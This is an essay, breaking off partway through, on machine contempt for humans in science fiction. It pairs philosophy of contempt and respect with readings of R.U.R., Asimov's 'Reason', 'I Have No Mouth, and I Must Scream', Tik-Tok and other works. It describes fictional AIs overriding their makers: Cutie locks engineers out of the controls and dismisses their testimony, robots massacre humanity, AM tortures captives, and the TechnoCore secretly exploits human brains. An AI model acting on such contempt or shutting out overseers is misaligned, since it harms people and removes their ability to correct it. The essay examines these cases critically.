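# Machine contempt for humans in science fiction and its influence on ideas about AI motives

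## What it means for a machine to look down on people

Machine contempt for human beings is an old and common theme of science fiction. An artificial mind, usually a robot or a computer, compares itself with people, finds them inferior and treats them accordingly. One machine keeps a few people alive so that it can torture them. Another paves over a town and its residents because it needs the ground. A third bans scissors because people could cut themselves. These machines have different attitudes toward people, though all three could be described as looking down on them. The reasons for expecting each attitude in a real machine also differ.

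The theme also matters outside literary criticism. People who have never worked with an AI system may have taken their idea of one from such stories. Language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, including these stories and discussions of them.

Malice is wanting another's harm for its own sake. The torturer is malicious because its goal is its victims' suffering, and it would fail if they stopped suffering. Indifference is giving another's interests no weight either way, and it doesn't require judging the other inferior. The paving machine may be merely indifferent, since it would pave an empty field in the same way, and the town would survive if the next valley had firmer soil. Condescension is treating someone as inferior while still attending to their welfare, usually by deciding for them, as in the scissors ban.

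Contempt is an attitude that ranks someone as low and therefore gives their interests little or no weight. None of the three machines has to feel it. The torturer might envy its victims instead. The paving machine shows contempt only if it noticed that people lived in the town, considered whether that mattered, and decided it did not because they were only people. The town is paved over either way, so readers need some access to the machine's reasons to tell which attitude the story describes. The scissors machine is harder to classify because it gives people's safety more weight than they do themselves but gives their opinions almost none.

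Moral status underlies all of these. Something has moral status if its interests count in their own right. A person has it, unlike a paving slab. A machine that dismisses people's interests may be making a claim about their moral status, or it may never have considered the subject.

### Contempt in moral philosophy

The philosopher Michelle Mason argued in *Contempt as a Moral Attitude* (2003) that contempt is sometimes justified. Recent moral philosophers had written little about the subject before then. Her leading example comes from Jean-Luc Godard's film *Le mépris*, in which Camille comes to believe that her husband Paul, a playwright, is leaving her open to a rich film producer's advances because the producer has given him work. She shuns his touch, refuses to explain herself and thinks him "not a man", but she does not take revenge. In Mason's analysis, Camille ranks Paul low in worth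 as a person because he has fallen short of an ideal that she accepts and that he ought to have met.

Mason contrasts contempt for what someone is with resentment of what someone did. A tenant who resents a roommate's mess may still like the roommate, but one who thinks "that slob" has probably moved on to contempt, and that description then affects how the tenant sees everything else the roommate does. Contempt also tends to make people withdraw from its object, so a contemptuous person may be content to leave the room, whereas a vengeful person wants to hurt somebody.

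Macalester Bell's book-length defence of contempt, *Hard Feelings*, followed in 2013. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bell identifies four features of contempt. It is directed at the whole person, dismisses that person as low by a standard the contemner cares about, involves a comparison in which the contemner ranks higher, and typically leads to withdrawal. Mason is more cautious about the comparison, since people can despise themselves and so need not think themselves superior in the relevant respect. Her account allows for a machine that despises its makers for a fault it inherited from them.

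The torturing machine is a doubtful case of contempt on either account. Bell distinguishes contempt from moral hatred, which need not involve comparison and drives a person towards the target. A machine that devotes its existence to hurting people is closely engaged with them. It may also despise them, but contempt does not explain why it tortures them.

The paving machine raises a different problem. Bell separates active contempt, in which the target appears as a threat, from passive contempt, in which the contemner hardly notices the target. Passive contempt is so close to indifference that philosophers also have trouble telling them apart. Mason reads Nietzsche as holding that the strong feel no contempt because they do not take others seriously enough, while Bell counts Nietzsche among those who commended the passive kind. A useful test is whether the machine would have spared the town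 if it had thought better of the residents. If so, it holds them in contempt, however little time it spends on them; otherwise, it is indifferent.

In a footnote about dogs, Mason considers whether anyone can despise a toy poodle. She suggests that a person who does so is either despising its breeders or treating the poodle as though it were a person. To feel contempt in her strict sense is to hold someone to a standard, and only a responsible being can fail one. A fictional machine that denounces human hypocrisy is therefore treating people as responsible beings. A machine that sees people only as meat doesn't hold them to a standard, so to it they are, in Mason's phrase, "beneath contempt". The broader definition given above covers both machines, since both rank people low and discount their interests for that reason.

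Mason also sets conditions for contempt to be accurate. The person must have violated an ideal that others could legitimately expect them to approach, the violation must come from a character trait that can be morally judged, and the person must be responsible for it. A racist's contempt fails these conditions because skin colour has no bearing on a person's worth and nobody is responsible for having it. Contempt for people because they think slowly, die, or are made of flesh fails for the same reasons. Contempt for human cruelty comes closer to meeting the conditions, at least when its target is cruel. Mason allows that groups can deserve contempt if they act as collective agents, but humankind as a whole hardly acts as one, so a machine that condemns all humans for the crimes of some is mistaken by her standard.

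### From low esteem to denied standing

Most of this debate relies on a distinction Stephen Darwall drew in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977). Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone for their merits, so people earn it, and it comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains recognition respect as a disposition to give some fact about a thing its proper weight in deciding what to do, and to accept the limits that follow. Bryan Lueck, in *Contempt, Respect, and Recognition*, gives the example of a judge at a criminal trial, whom nobody in court may insult, interrupt or bribe. A defendant who thinks the judge is a fool still owes him this respect. Recognition respect for persons works in the same way, but it is owed to someone just because they are a person.

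Mason and Bell both use the distinction to defend contempt. Camille withholds esteem from Paul, but he keeps his standing with her, and she does not think she may treat him however she likes.

The frightening machines of fiction move from low esteem for people (people are slow, violent and forgetful) to denying them moral standing (what happens to people does not matter). The second judgment follows from the first only with the added premise that how much someone's interests count depends on how well they perform. A story can depend on this premise without any character stating it.

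The idea that a person's worth can be measured has human precedents. Hobbes wrote that a man's worth is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. A computer that values a human brain at the cost of the equivalent hardware takes much the same view. Kant answered that persons have a dignity beyond any price, whatever their merits. His answer departed from the hierarchical notion of respect, which Roberto Mordacci argues in *A Short History and Theory of Respect* is the fundamental one. Mordacci considers the egalitarian notion mainly an achievement of the Enlightenment. Philosophers still disagree about what gives a person standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists candidates such as the capacity for rational activity or for moral agency, and notes that some of them might admit sophisticated robots while excluding some human beings. A machine that ranks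 everyone by reasoning power, and so places itself near the top, is applying a criterion that humans proposed.

Philosophers also disagree about whether contempt always goes beyond low esteem to deny a person's moral standing. Kant held that to despise people is to deny them the respect owed to human beings in general. Thomas Hill, a present-day Kantian, describes contempt as a deep dismissal that signals the conversation is over. Mason replies that blaming people treats them as members of the moral community, and that they are really excluded when others stop blaming them and start handling them as objects of treatment. A later commentary, *Contempt as the absence of appraisal, not recognition, respect* (Mason 2017), separates reactive contempt, which may signal to its target a need for reform, from a nonreactive kind that writes the target off as beyond reform. Mason adds that the first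 can decay into the second. That decay is probably the closest match in the philosophical literature to stories in which a machine is at first disappointed in humanity and eventually gets rid of it.

Lueck thinks that neither of Darwall's two kinds of respect captures what contempt denies. Samuel Pufendorf, writing in the seventeenth century, counted a cheap or unsuitable gift as a sign of contempt, yet the giver hardly denies that the recipient is a person. Lueck also argues that if contempt were just low esteem, nobody would find its morality difficult, because there is nothing wrong with thinking a messy roommate a slob. Drawing on the social philosopher Axel Honneth, he proposes that to despise people is to refuse them the recognition they need to see themselves as having needs that matter, claims worth hearing and abilities worth something to others. He admits that the roommate argument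 relies on his own intuitions about the word "contempt", but his proposal identifies a kind of slight that Darwall's distinction doesn't explain well.

The machine that bans scissors slights people in this way, because it takes their needs seriously but never treats them as having anything to contribute to the decision. The philosopher P. F. Strawson called this stance the "objective attitude", in which one views somebody as a thing "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Adults take it towards small children for good reason. A machine that takes it permanently towards everybody denies people a part of their standing that a torturer may leave intact, since a torturer who wants victims to feel guilty must still regard them as answerable for their actions. Philosophers disagree about whether protecting people against their will is always disrespectful. Some hold that respect forbids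 interfering with people's own decisions, others that it can require shielding them from decisions that would harm them. A ban on scissors is clearly disrespectful only because the danger is so small.

### Four questions to ask of a fictional machine

Much of the confusion about such characters comes from inferring a whole personality from a single remark or atrocity. It helps to ask separately what the machine values, why it ranks people lower, what it does as a result, and what could change its mind.

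A machine's contempt for people doesn't give it a goal. Two machines could have the same low opinion of humanity, but if one wanted land and the other wanted to be left alone, only the first would be dangerous. Mason and Bell both treat withdrawal as the natural expression of contempt, so contempt alone doesn't explain why a machine in a story would go to war against humanity. The missing motive could be fear or a need for resources.

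The reason a machine ranks people below itself shows whether it is blaming them or merely sorting them. Some stories give no reason, and then the evidence for contempt is weak. It also matters whether the machine harms people as a result of this ranking, which means it would have acted differently if it had thought more highly of them.

The question about changing the machine's mind comes from the conditions that both philosophers place on justified contempt. Mason requires contempt to respond to evidence that favours forgiveness, such as sincere remorse, though she thinks it reasonable to demand proof of a changed character. Bell likewise requires the person who feels contempt to respond to reasons for giving it up. A long peace could in principle win over a machine that despises people for their wars, but nothing could win over one that despises them for being made of meat. An indifferent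 machine has no opinion of people to revise, so the only hope is to change its incentives. A condescending machine is hard to persuade for a practical reason, because people who may never touch scissors cannot show that they can use them safely.

Taking the questions one at a time also helps avoid anthropomorphism, which is attributing human feelings, motives or social attitudes to something that may lack them. The psychologist Ira Roseman (2018), in *Rejecting the Unworthy*, treats contempt as a syndrome made up of thoughts of the other's unworthiness, feelings of revulsion, bodily, expressive and behavioural responses, and characteristic goals. In people these tend to occur together, but a machine might have a low estimate of human competence and a policy of ignoring human advice without feeling any revulsion. An author is free to give a fictional computer the whole syndrome, but a reader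 who sees one element in a real system would be wrong to assume the rest.

### Three claims about the stories

Discussions of this fiction often treat three separate claims as one: that a story predicts the motives of real machines, that it changes what readers believe about machines, and that it changes how language models behave. Close reading and counts across many works show what authors have imagined, but they don't by themselves support any of these claims.

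The claim about prediction depends on observing actual systems and on philosophical argument about whether intelligence brings particular values with it. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, is part of that argument. For the claim about readers, surveys and interviews can show that beliefs and stories go together, but showing that a story caused a belief requires experiments that give the story to only some participants. The claim about language models requires experiments in which researchers vary a model's training text or prompt and then measure what the model does.

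Evidence for one claim is not evidence for another. A film might wrongly persuade millions of people that computers will despise them, and a survey that found widespread fear of contemptuous machines would be evidence about the public, not about machines. But if models do pick up behavior from stories about machines, a story's influence could make its forecast partly true, even if the forecast had no basis when it was written.

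## Stories in which machines openly despise or hate people

Some fictional machines openly state their low opinion of people, which makes them good first cases for the four questions about a machine's values, reasons, actions and openness to persuasion. The five works discussed here date from 1863 to 1983. In the earliest, Samuel Butler imagined machines that outrank people without despising them, and later writers added the contempt.

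### Butler's kindly masters

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor of *The Press* in Christchurch. The newspaper printed it on 13 June 1863, signed Cellarius, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He argues that their usefulness to people determines which ones survive, as natural selection does for living things, and that some keep useless parts that show their ancestry. He describes the watch as a smaller, more advanced relative of the thirteenth-century clock that may one day drive clocks to extinction.

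Butler then asks which creature will succeed humankind as ruler of the earth, and answers that people are building it themselves. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race," he writes. People will be inferior in power and also in self-control, because the machines will feel no jealousy, avarice, ambition or regret. He expects people to look up to the machines. He never mentions what the machines will think of people, but minds that are always calm would have little reason for contempt.

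Butler expects the machines to rule mildly. People will be to them what horses and dogs are to people now, and will probably live better in captivity than they did in the wild. His main argument is that the machines will need people to feed them, repair them, bury them and above all help produce their young, so they would suffer badly if humankind died out. He also sees the weak point in this argument. Machines already help to make machines, and he thinks people would like nothing more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". If that happened, the machines would lose their main reason to be kind.

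His other evidence is that people treat animals kindly. He maintains that the human use of meat has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away. It is hard to believe he meant this, because he was a sheep farmer and knew that the animals people cared for were usually slaughtered.

After this reassurance, Butler calls for "war to the death" against every machine. He has given no sign that the machines will hurt anyone, so he must be objecting to the subjection itself, even if the machines treat people well. He adds that if people think such a war impossible, their servitude has already begun and they are "absolutely acquiescent" in it.

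Nine years later Butler published the novel *Erewhon*. In his preface to the revised edition, he recalled that the newspaper article was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, though, a traveller relays the argument from a treatise by a learned Erewhonian, which had persuaded his countrymen to destroy their machines. The lines about the inferior race and about acquiescence in bondage, which summaries of *Erewhon* sometimes credit to this scholar, come from Butler's pseudonymous letter to The Press.

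The Erewhonian scholar also hopes that the machines will treat people kindly because they need them, but he expects them to rule "with a rod of iron". He predicts that the change will be too gradual to suddenly shock people's sense of what they are owed. Another Erewhonian replies that machines are just extra human limbs, in which case they are not a separate race that could look down on people.

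Butler never says that the machines rank people lower, so he doesn't explain why they would. Even "condescension" may overstate their regard for people. A farmer may feed a horse only because he needs it for ploughing, without caring about its welfare, and Butler's machines could be looking after people for the same reason. Persuading the machines to think better of people would then change little, because people are safe as long as they are useful.

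### Rossum's robots and the value of work

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot", and its robots hate people. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers on a remote island and ships them worldwide. The robots are biological. The factory has vats of liver and brain, a mill that spins nerves and veins, and mixers for flesh, which the staff call dough. It is mainly the people who sell the robots who consider them machines. When a visitor, Helena Glory, refuses to believe that the director's typist is a robot, he offers to have the typist cut open, explaining that "you don't kill a machine."

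The play is weak evidence about computers because its rebels have nerves and, in the later models, hearts that flutter with fear. It is more useful as an account of what has to happen before an artificial worker starts to despise its owners.

Ordinary robots in Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* have no opinion of people. Sulla, a robot typist, would go to the dissection room without protest, and the robot who would take her there says that he does not understand pity. In the English stage version, the head of robot psychology says that robots love nobody, including themselves. Robots are already stronger than people and have far better memories, so Sulla could easily compare herself with her employer, but the result would mean nothing to her.

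Ten years later Helena has married the director, Harry Domin, and a robot named Radius has run amok. Helena had put him in the library so that he could read everything and show the world that robots were people's equals. When she asks why he hates people, he answers that they cannot work as robots can and "give merely orders". He says he wants no master. She suggests that the company might put him in charge of other robots, and he replies that he wants to be the master of people.

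If Radius really knows the work better than the people who direct it, he has a reason to ignore their orders, but it doesn't follow that he is entitled to give them orders. To claim that right, he has to assume that the more capable should rule. The company's managers share this assumption and have never asked the robots for their opinion.

In a manifesto, the first robot union soon extends his complaint to the whole species. The robots call man "our enemy and the blight of the universe". They say that they are stronger, more intelligent and more developed than people, and that man is a parasite on them. They then order robots everywhere to kill all men and women, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and go back to work. Domin, outraged by the language, asks, "Who the hell taught them to use phrases like that?"

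Domin and his colleagues taught the robots much of this contempt. Domin tells Helena at their first meeting that the best worker is the cheapest one, with the fewest needs. In the stage version his technical director, Fabry, says that the human machine was "terribly imperfect" and had to go sooner or later. He adds that one robot can replace two and a half workmen and that childhood is an absurd waste of time from a technical point of view. The robots judge their owners by the same standard, and the owners fail badly because they now do hardly any work. The massacre also has a human model, since governments have been buying robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 people on their commander's orders.

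The charge of parasitism is half true. People in the play live off robot labour and have even stopped having children. But the robots cannot reproduce, so they need the factory and the manuscript in which old Rossum recorded his method. The directors plan to escape with the manuscript and wait for the robots to beg for it. The plan fails because the robots board the escape ship first, and Helena has already burned the manuscript. Čapek's robots depend on people as Butler expected his machines to, but they kill almost everyone anyway.

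In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots spare one man, the elderly builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. Contempt describes their attitude better than indifference, because they think better of Alquist than of the others. Other people might also have been spared if they had done manual work, but nobody tells them this in time.

The play gives a specific cause for the hatred. During the siege Dr Gall, who runs the physiology department, confesses that he secretly changed the robots' "irritability". In the stage version he says they are now "aware of their superiority, and they hate us". When Helena had earlier asked him whether hatred was also a human trait, he had replied, "Even that is progress." He made the change at her request, because she believed that robots more like people would not hate humans.

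Gall explains that the older robots, though superior by the company's standards, hated nobody, and that the new ones began to hate people after he gave them something closer to a human temperament. So in the play, ability doesn't produce contempt unless somebody adds the capacity to resent an inferior master. That fits Čapek's answer to critics who dwelt on the robots. An online introduction to the play from Seton Hill University, also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, quotes him as saying he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Others have read the revolt as a story about slavery or empire, which would also make the robots' hatred a human one.

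### QT-1's argument

Of the five works, Isaac Asimov's short story "Reason" (1941) contains the clearest argument for human inferiority, and its robot harms nobody. The story is set on a space station that collects solar energy and beams it to Earth and other planets. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have assembled a new kind of robot, QT-1, nicknamed Cutie, to run the station without human supervisors. Cutie is the first robot to wonder where he came from. Powell tells him that the two men put him together from parts, but Cutie finds this hard to believe.

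He thinks it over and returns with an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People are made of soft, weak material. They get their energy by inefficiently burning food, fall unconscious at regular intervals, and work less well after small changes in temperature or air pressure.
2. Cutie is made of strong metal. He uses electricity with almost no waste, is always conscious and tolerates extreme conditions.
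3. Cutie is therefore superior to people.
4. No being can create another being superior to itself.
5. People therefore did not create Cutie.

The first two premises are reasonable as engineering claims. Donovan's half-eaten sandwich is an inefficient fuel, and a robot who never sleeps has a real advantage on a space station. The conclusion also follows from the premises if "superior" means the same thing throughout. The problem is the fourth premise, which Cutie regards as self-evident.

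There are familiar counterexamples to Cutie's premise that a maker cannot produce something superior to itself. People build cranes that lift more than they can, and mediocre chess players have written programs that beat them. The premise has a precedent in Descartes' argument in the *Meditations* that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, and Powell does call Cutie a robot Descartes. But Descartes was writing about degrees of reality, while Cutie's list covers endurance, fuel and sleep, and a maker can certainly produce something that outdoes it on those.

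Cutie might reply that he means superiority overall. Then the third step fails, because he has compared himself with people only where he does well. Their physical weaknesses are very little evidence of what they can build. He has not considered who had the knowledge to design a robot brain, which matters most when the question is who made him.

Cutie reasons that if people did not make him, something else must have. He decides that it was the station's energy converter, since everyone aboard serves it, and he calls it the Master. In his theology, the Master first made humans, the lowest and easiest type, then replaced them with ordinary robots, and finally made Cutie to take over from the last humans. This is the weakest part of his argument, because nobody has seen the converter make anything and there is no reason to think it has a mind.

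The engineers, Powell and Donovan, try to change Cutie's mind with evidence. They assemble another robot in front of him, and he correctly objects that they have only put together parts they did not make. They refer him to the station's books, and he decides that the Master supplied those stories of distant planets for minds too crude to handle the truth. Powell eventually gives up. Cutie reasons carefully from his assumptions and reinterprets any fact that might count against them.

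The other robots accept Cutie as the Master's prophet and keep the two engineers out of the control room. The engineers are alarmed because an approaching electron storm could knock the energy beam out of focus, and even a slight error would burn a large area of Earth. Cutie doesn't believe that Earth exists. After the storm, the engineers check the records and find that he held the beam perfectly steady.

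Cutie could hold the beam steady without true beliefs about people or planets because the job only required keeping certain dials in balance. The engineers would have done this to protect Earth, while Cutie did it because he believed the Master wished it. In the version collected in *I, Robot* (1950), Powell also explains Cutie's behavior using Asimov's laws of robotics, which put protecting people from harm above obeying them. He suggests that Cutie knew, on some level, that he could hold the beam more steadily than the men could, and so had to keep them away from the controls whatever they ordered. If Powell is right, Cutie's low opinion of human competence helped save human lives.

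This happy ending depends partly on luck. Cutie's religion and human safety happen to require the same dial settings, so his contempt for human testimony does no harm as long as the instruments are right. If a dial had been faulty, a human operator who learned that a city was burning would have turned off the beam, but Cutie would have dismissed the news as part of the illusion and gone on serving the Master.

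It is debatable whether he holds people in contempt. He introduces his list of human defects with "I say this in no spirit of contempt", a disclaimer that often signals the opposite. He ignores the engineers' views and wishes about running the station, but he is fond of them and offers them food, clothing and shelter for as long as they live. When they leave for Earth, he thinks they are going to their end and kindly avoids upsetting them by telling them so. Most of this is condescension, since he looks after people he considers inferior but makes their decisions for them.

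### AM's hatred and Tik-Tok's education

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the machine AM began as a set of underground computers that the great powers built to run a world war. It became conscious, killed nearly everyone on Earth and saved five people to torture. When the story opens, it has kept them alive for 109 years. It starves them, rebuilds their bodies and minds, and stops them from killing themselves.

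AM tells its captives that it has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that engraving the word "hate" on every minute part of them would not express a billionth of what it feels. In this speech, AM doesn't criticize people as slow, stupid or cruel, and it never claims to be better than they are.

The explanation comes from Ted, one of the five, who narrates the story. He believes that people accidentally gave AM a mind and then left it with nothing to do. It could think, but it could not go anywhere or belong anywhere. It killed the human race in a rage but was still trapped. On this account, AM compares itself with its victims and finds that, though tiny and helpless, they had bodies and a world to move about in, which it lacks. It has taken both from them.

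Ted also mentions a loathing that machines have always had for the "weak, soft creatures" who built them. This sounds like contempt, but it fits badly with the rest of his explanation. If machines had always loathed people, AM would have hated them even without being confined. Ted is also an unreliable narrator, who insists that AM has left his mind alone while showing clear signs of paranoia about his companions. The story gives much better evidence that AM hates people than that it looks down on them.

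AM wants its captives to suffer, so its attitude is malice. A better opinion of people would not help them and might give AM more to envy. Being freed might once have changed AM's mind, but it has killed everyone who could have freed it. Taking revenge on its captives leaves it as confined as before. When Ted and another captive kill the others, AM turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot hurt itself, because it cannot bring back the dead and would have nobody left to hate without him.

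The narrator of John Sladek's novel *Tik-Tok* (1983) is a household robot who shares his name with the mechanical man in L. Frank Baum's Oz books. Robots in the novel are supposed to have "asimov circuits" that stop them from harming people, but Tik-Tok discovers that nothing stops him. He murders a blind child, and a mural he paints at about the same time makes him famous as an artist. He then prospers in business, crime and politics, and becomes vice president of the United States.

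The joke is that Tik-Tok has to change very little to succeed. His owners have treated robots as toys, servants or scrap, and one of them enjoys destroying them. Tik-Tok learns from them that an owner may do what he likes with anyone who does not count, and he then decides that people do not count. His contempt for people is mostly modelled on their contempt for robots. The public would have feared a rebellious robot, but his ambition charms them.

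Imitation of his owners explains the style of Tik-Tok's crimes better than it explains why he commits them. Other robots in Sladek's novel are treated the same way and remain obedient, but Tik-Tok lacks working circuits to restrain him. His owners' cruelty gives him a model but does not by itself make him a murderer. Sladek was writing satire and did not need to decide which cause mattered more, but anyone who cites the novel as a warning about mistreating robots does, because kinder owners would not have repaired the circuits.

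### Comparing, and caring about the result

From Čapek onwards, all these machines compare themselves with people and care about the result. Radius cannot bear to take orders from people who work less well than he does. Cutie refuses to believe that creatures inferior to him could have made him, and founds a religion that ranks him above them. AM compares its captivity with the freedom people once had. Tik-Tok wants what successful people have and gets it by behaving as they do.

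Superior ability alone explains very little about why a machine would despise people. Sulla is stronger than Domin and has a better memory, but she would walk to her own dissection if he told her to. Butler's machines surpass people in every way he can think of, but they are contented and don't mention it. Neither Sulla nor Butler's machines care how they rank against people, and contempt, envy and wounded pride all require caring about rank.

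The harm in these stories also does not increase with the severity of the machine's judgment. Cutie gives the longest list of human defects but holds the beam steady, while AM does the worst things it can think of without listing any. The harm depends on what each machine wants. Cutie wants to keep the dials in balance, which happens to protect people, and AM wants revenge. The robots in *R.U.R.* want to work without masters, and their low opinion of people matters because they use it to decide whom to spare.

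These machines also judge people by human standards. Radius judges them by the output his makers advertised, Cutie sounds like an engineer reviewing a rival product, and Tik-Tok has adopted the ambitions of his owners' society. Human readers recognise such standards at once and may feel the sting of failing them. They might feel less insulted by a machine that looked down on people for some reason of its own.

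These stories don't rule out that a real machine could care about its rank, but most of them give their machines that concern without explaining it, as an author may give a character a temper. Only Čapek gives it a cause. In his play, the robots can't hate anybody until a scientist changes their irritability, which he does because a well-meaning woman hoped the change would make them kinder.

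## Stories in which people are meat, processors or pests

The machines that hate or despise people mostly treat them as rivals. Radius wants his master's job, and AM envies its victims' bodies. In other stories, people are a substance, a component or a nuisance, and rivalry plays little part. The minds that see them this way are not always machines, and some feel nothing stronger than distaste.

Several of these stories are based on the idea that a human being is only organic computation. A brain takes in signals, transforms them and sends out others, roughly as a computer does, but with wet tissue. The idea combines the claim that people are computation with the claim, implied by the word "only", that this makes them unimportant.

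### What "only" adds

Philosophers disagree about whether thinking is computation. If it is, people and machines belong in the same category, but that alone doesn't rank one above the other. Antikythera, a think tank that studies the philosophy of computation, describes modern computers as quickly evolving approximations of the natural computation that genes, molecules and neurons carry out.

Scientists can also measure life and computing on the same scale. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes calculations by a team that treats life on Earth as a four-billion-year-old "information economy". The team estimates that artificial computing now uses about two ten-millionths of the energy that Earth receives from the sun. If exponential growth continues, computing will need more power than the biosphere does in roughly a century. A machine that studied these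 figures might conclude that it would compete with forests for energy, but it couldn't learn from them whose needs mattered more.

A machine that recognised people as fellow computers might also fear them. In Centauri Dreams' *Attack of the Carbon Units* (2022), the narrator, evidently a machine, speculates that organic computers could evolve, build spacecraft and even construct mechanical computers to help them think. It expects these creatures to enslave machine minds, see its own kind as alien and try to destroy it, but it doesn't sneer at them.

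When a fictional computer says people are "only" processors, it can mean that nothing about them matters except that they compute. This is a problem for the computer, because the same description fits it. "Only" can also mean that people are an inferior kind of computation, a claim that requires a standard of comparison. Four possible standards appear in fiction: speed, durability, purity of material, and purpose.

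### Speed and durability

In Brian Aldiss's story "Neanderthal Planet" (1969), intelligent machines run a future Manhattan. Because they think and communicate much faster and more precisely than people, they find people and their problems primitive and mostly dull. They keep the 19,940 remaining humans on a reserve and ignore them unless one wanders out.

The difference in speed is real. A nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the switches on a chip can change billions of times. That gives the machines a good reason not to consult people in an emergency, and perhaps a reason to avoid talking to them. But slowness is a fault in a computer because somebody is waiting for its answer. People rarely judge a human life that way, though the technical director in *R.U.R.* does when he dismisses childhood as a waste of time. The machines could conclude that people matter less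 because they are slower only by assuming that people exist to produce answers for them.

One of the captives, a writer named Anderson, escapes from the reserve. A robot that has taken the name Euler catches him, and Euler's superior, Dominant, insists on questioning him about the last story he published. In it, settlers on a distant planet discover that humans are part Neanderthal. Those with more of that ancestry revert to primitive life, and the main character eventually runs happily into the forest to join them. The machines demand to know what this means. Anderson first says that he made it up for fun, then suggests that a society can't advance while something primitive is holding it back.

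Within a week the machines have gone. Anderson's wife congratulates him on tricking them, but he says he really does think people were holding them back. The machines spoke English, had humanlike bodies, used personal names and kept up other inefficient habits they had picked up from humans.

The machines had been looking down on people while imitating them. Although they found humans dull, they changed their whole way of life after hearing an idea from one. It is hard to say whether they feel contempt or indifference. Dominant's curiosity about Anderson suggests that the machines will interview a human they find more interesting, which would make their attitude passive contempt, but Anderson still has to return to the reserve afterwards.

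Durability is also a poor standard for ranking beings. A story in the science fiction magazine Lightspeed follows a crew of escaped machines. One of them, Friendly, is covered in flesh because she used to work in a luxury hotel. The narrator calls this impractical, since any sharp nail or change in temperature could damage her. The criticism is fair, although flesh can heal, unlike a steel panel, but it doesn't lower Friendly's standing in the crew. Ranking her lower would require assuming that harm matters less when it happens to something easily harmed, and people assume roughly the opposite about babies.

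### Meat

Terry Bisson's "They're Made Out of Meat", which the magazine *Omni* published in 1991, consists entirely of a conversation between two travellers who have found intelligent life on a planet that is obviously Earth. They have taken several inhabitants aboard their ships and probed them, and one traveller is trying to convince the other that the creatures are meat all the way through.

Bisson (1991) never says what the speakers are, though it is easy to remember them as machines. When one of them hears that the radio signals from the planet come from machines, it wants to meet whoever built the machines and is appalled to learn that meat did. The American broadcaster Public Radio International calls the speakers "space aliens" in its introduction to a performance of the story, PRI's *They're Made Out of Meat* (2011). The story is therefore evidence about how an outsider might see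 flesh, and only by extension about machines.

The speakers object specifically to humans being made entirely of meat. The short human life span merely amuses them. They don't mind carbon, since one of them hopes humans will turn out to resemble the orfolei, a carbon-based species that only passes through a meat stage. They would also tolerate a meat head with a plasma brain inside, like that of another species. They can't object to slowness either, since at the end they look forward to hearing from a shy intelligence that lives in a star and was last in touch two galactic rotations ago, which is nearly half a billion years.

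The better-informed speaker explains that the meat thinks, is conscious, loves and dreams. The rules require them to contact and welcome every sentient race "without prejudice, fear or favor", and neither speaker doubts that humans qualify. They still agree to erase the records and mark the whole sector as unoccupied. They have also altered the memories of the people they probed so that those people will think they had a dream.

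This story fits the philosophers' account of contempt better than any of the hateful machines do. The speakers have a low opinion of humans, which in Stephen Darwall's terms is a lack of esteem. They also refuse humans recognition, although they know the rule that requires it, and they withdraw. Nothing people do could change this, because the speakers object to what humans are made of. In the final line, one speaker, thinking of the intelligence in the star, reflects on how cold the universe would be for somebody who was all alone.

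The purity standard is the weakest of the four as an argument. What a mind is made of could matter if it affected what the mind could do or feel, but the speakers in Bisson's story have already settled that question in humanity's favour, and their disgust adds no further fact. Their disgust is also odd, because disgust helps humans avoid rotten food and infection, and it isn't clear what use it would be to a being that neither ate nor fell ill. If a machine found flesh revolting, something in its history would have to explain why.

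The Polish writer Stanisław Lem gave his robots the same squeamishness and made fun of it. His *Fables for Robots* (1964) and *The Cyberiad* (1965) are mock fairy tales about robot kings, knights and princesses. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* contrasts their cleverness with the more earnest philosophy in other robot stories. Humans rarely appear in Lem's tales, and Anders and Krell's *Robot Separatists* points out that a human in *The Cyberiad* is called a "paleface". Michael Kandel's English translation takes the word from Westerns, where Native American characters use it for white settlers, so a white reader sees it from the viewpoint of those who use it.

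In one tale from *The Cyberiad*, Princess Crystal refuses all her robot suitors and announces that she will marry only a paleface. Prince Ferrix, who loves her, has a wise adviser disguise him as one, mainly by covering his shining body with filth. The princess tests him by asking where palefaces come from. He replies that they began as mould on a polluted planet, crawled out of the sea, ate one another, stood up on chalky scaffolding and eventually built machines. Those machines, he says, led to better ones and finally to perfect ones, because everything from the atom to the galaxy is a machine.

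This creed contains the first half of the idea about organic computation and goes further by treating the entire universe as a machine. Palefaces should therefore count as machines too. The robots are still disgusted by them, even though palefaces built the robots' ancestors. The only reasons the prince gives are that palefaces are soft, wet and descended from slime.

The princess then asks how palefaces live. Ferrix tells her that in the morning they pour water over themselves and also into themselves, for pleasure. When something upsets them they shake and salt water runs from their eyes, and when something pleases them they shake with fairly dry eyes. These are accurate descriptions of washing, drinking, crying and laughing. The tone is one of disgust, although nothing described is disgusting. People have often talked about foreigners' food and bodies in this way. Lem later treated the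 distance between human and machine minds more seriously in *Golem XIV*, the lectures of a fictional supercomputer.

### Processors

Dan Simmons's novels *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) come closest to treating people literally as computers. The TechnoCore, a civilization of artificial intelligences that broke away from human control, still advises the human government and runs the farcasters, a network of portals that people use to travel between planets. The second novel reveals that the Core lives inside this network and secretly uses the brains of people passing through. According to the online essay *How to Solve AI Data Center Problems*, the most explicit novel in the series is a later one, *The Rise of Endymion*, in which the Core has been using the neurons of billions of travellers as a neural network for its Ultimate Intelligence, the godlike mind it wants to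 build.

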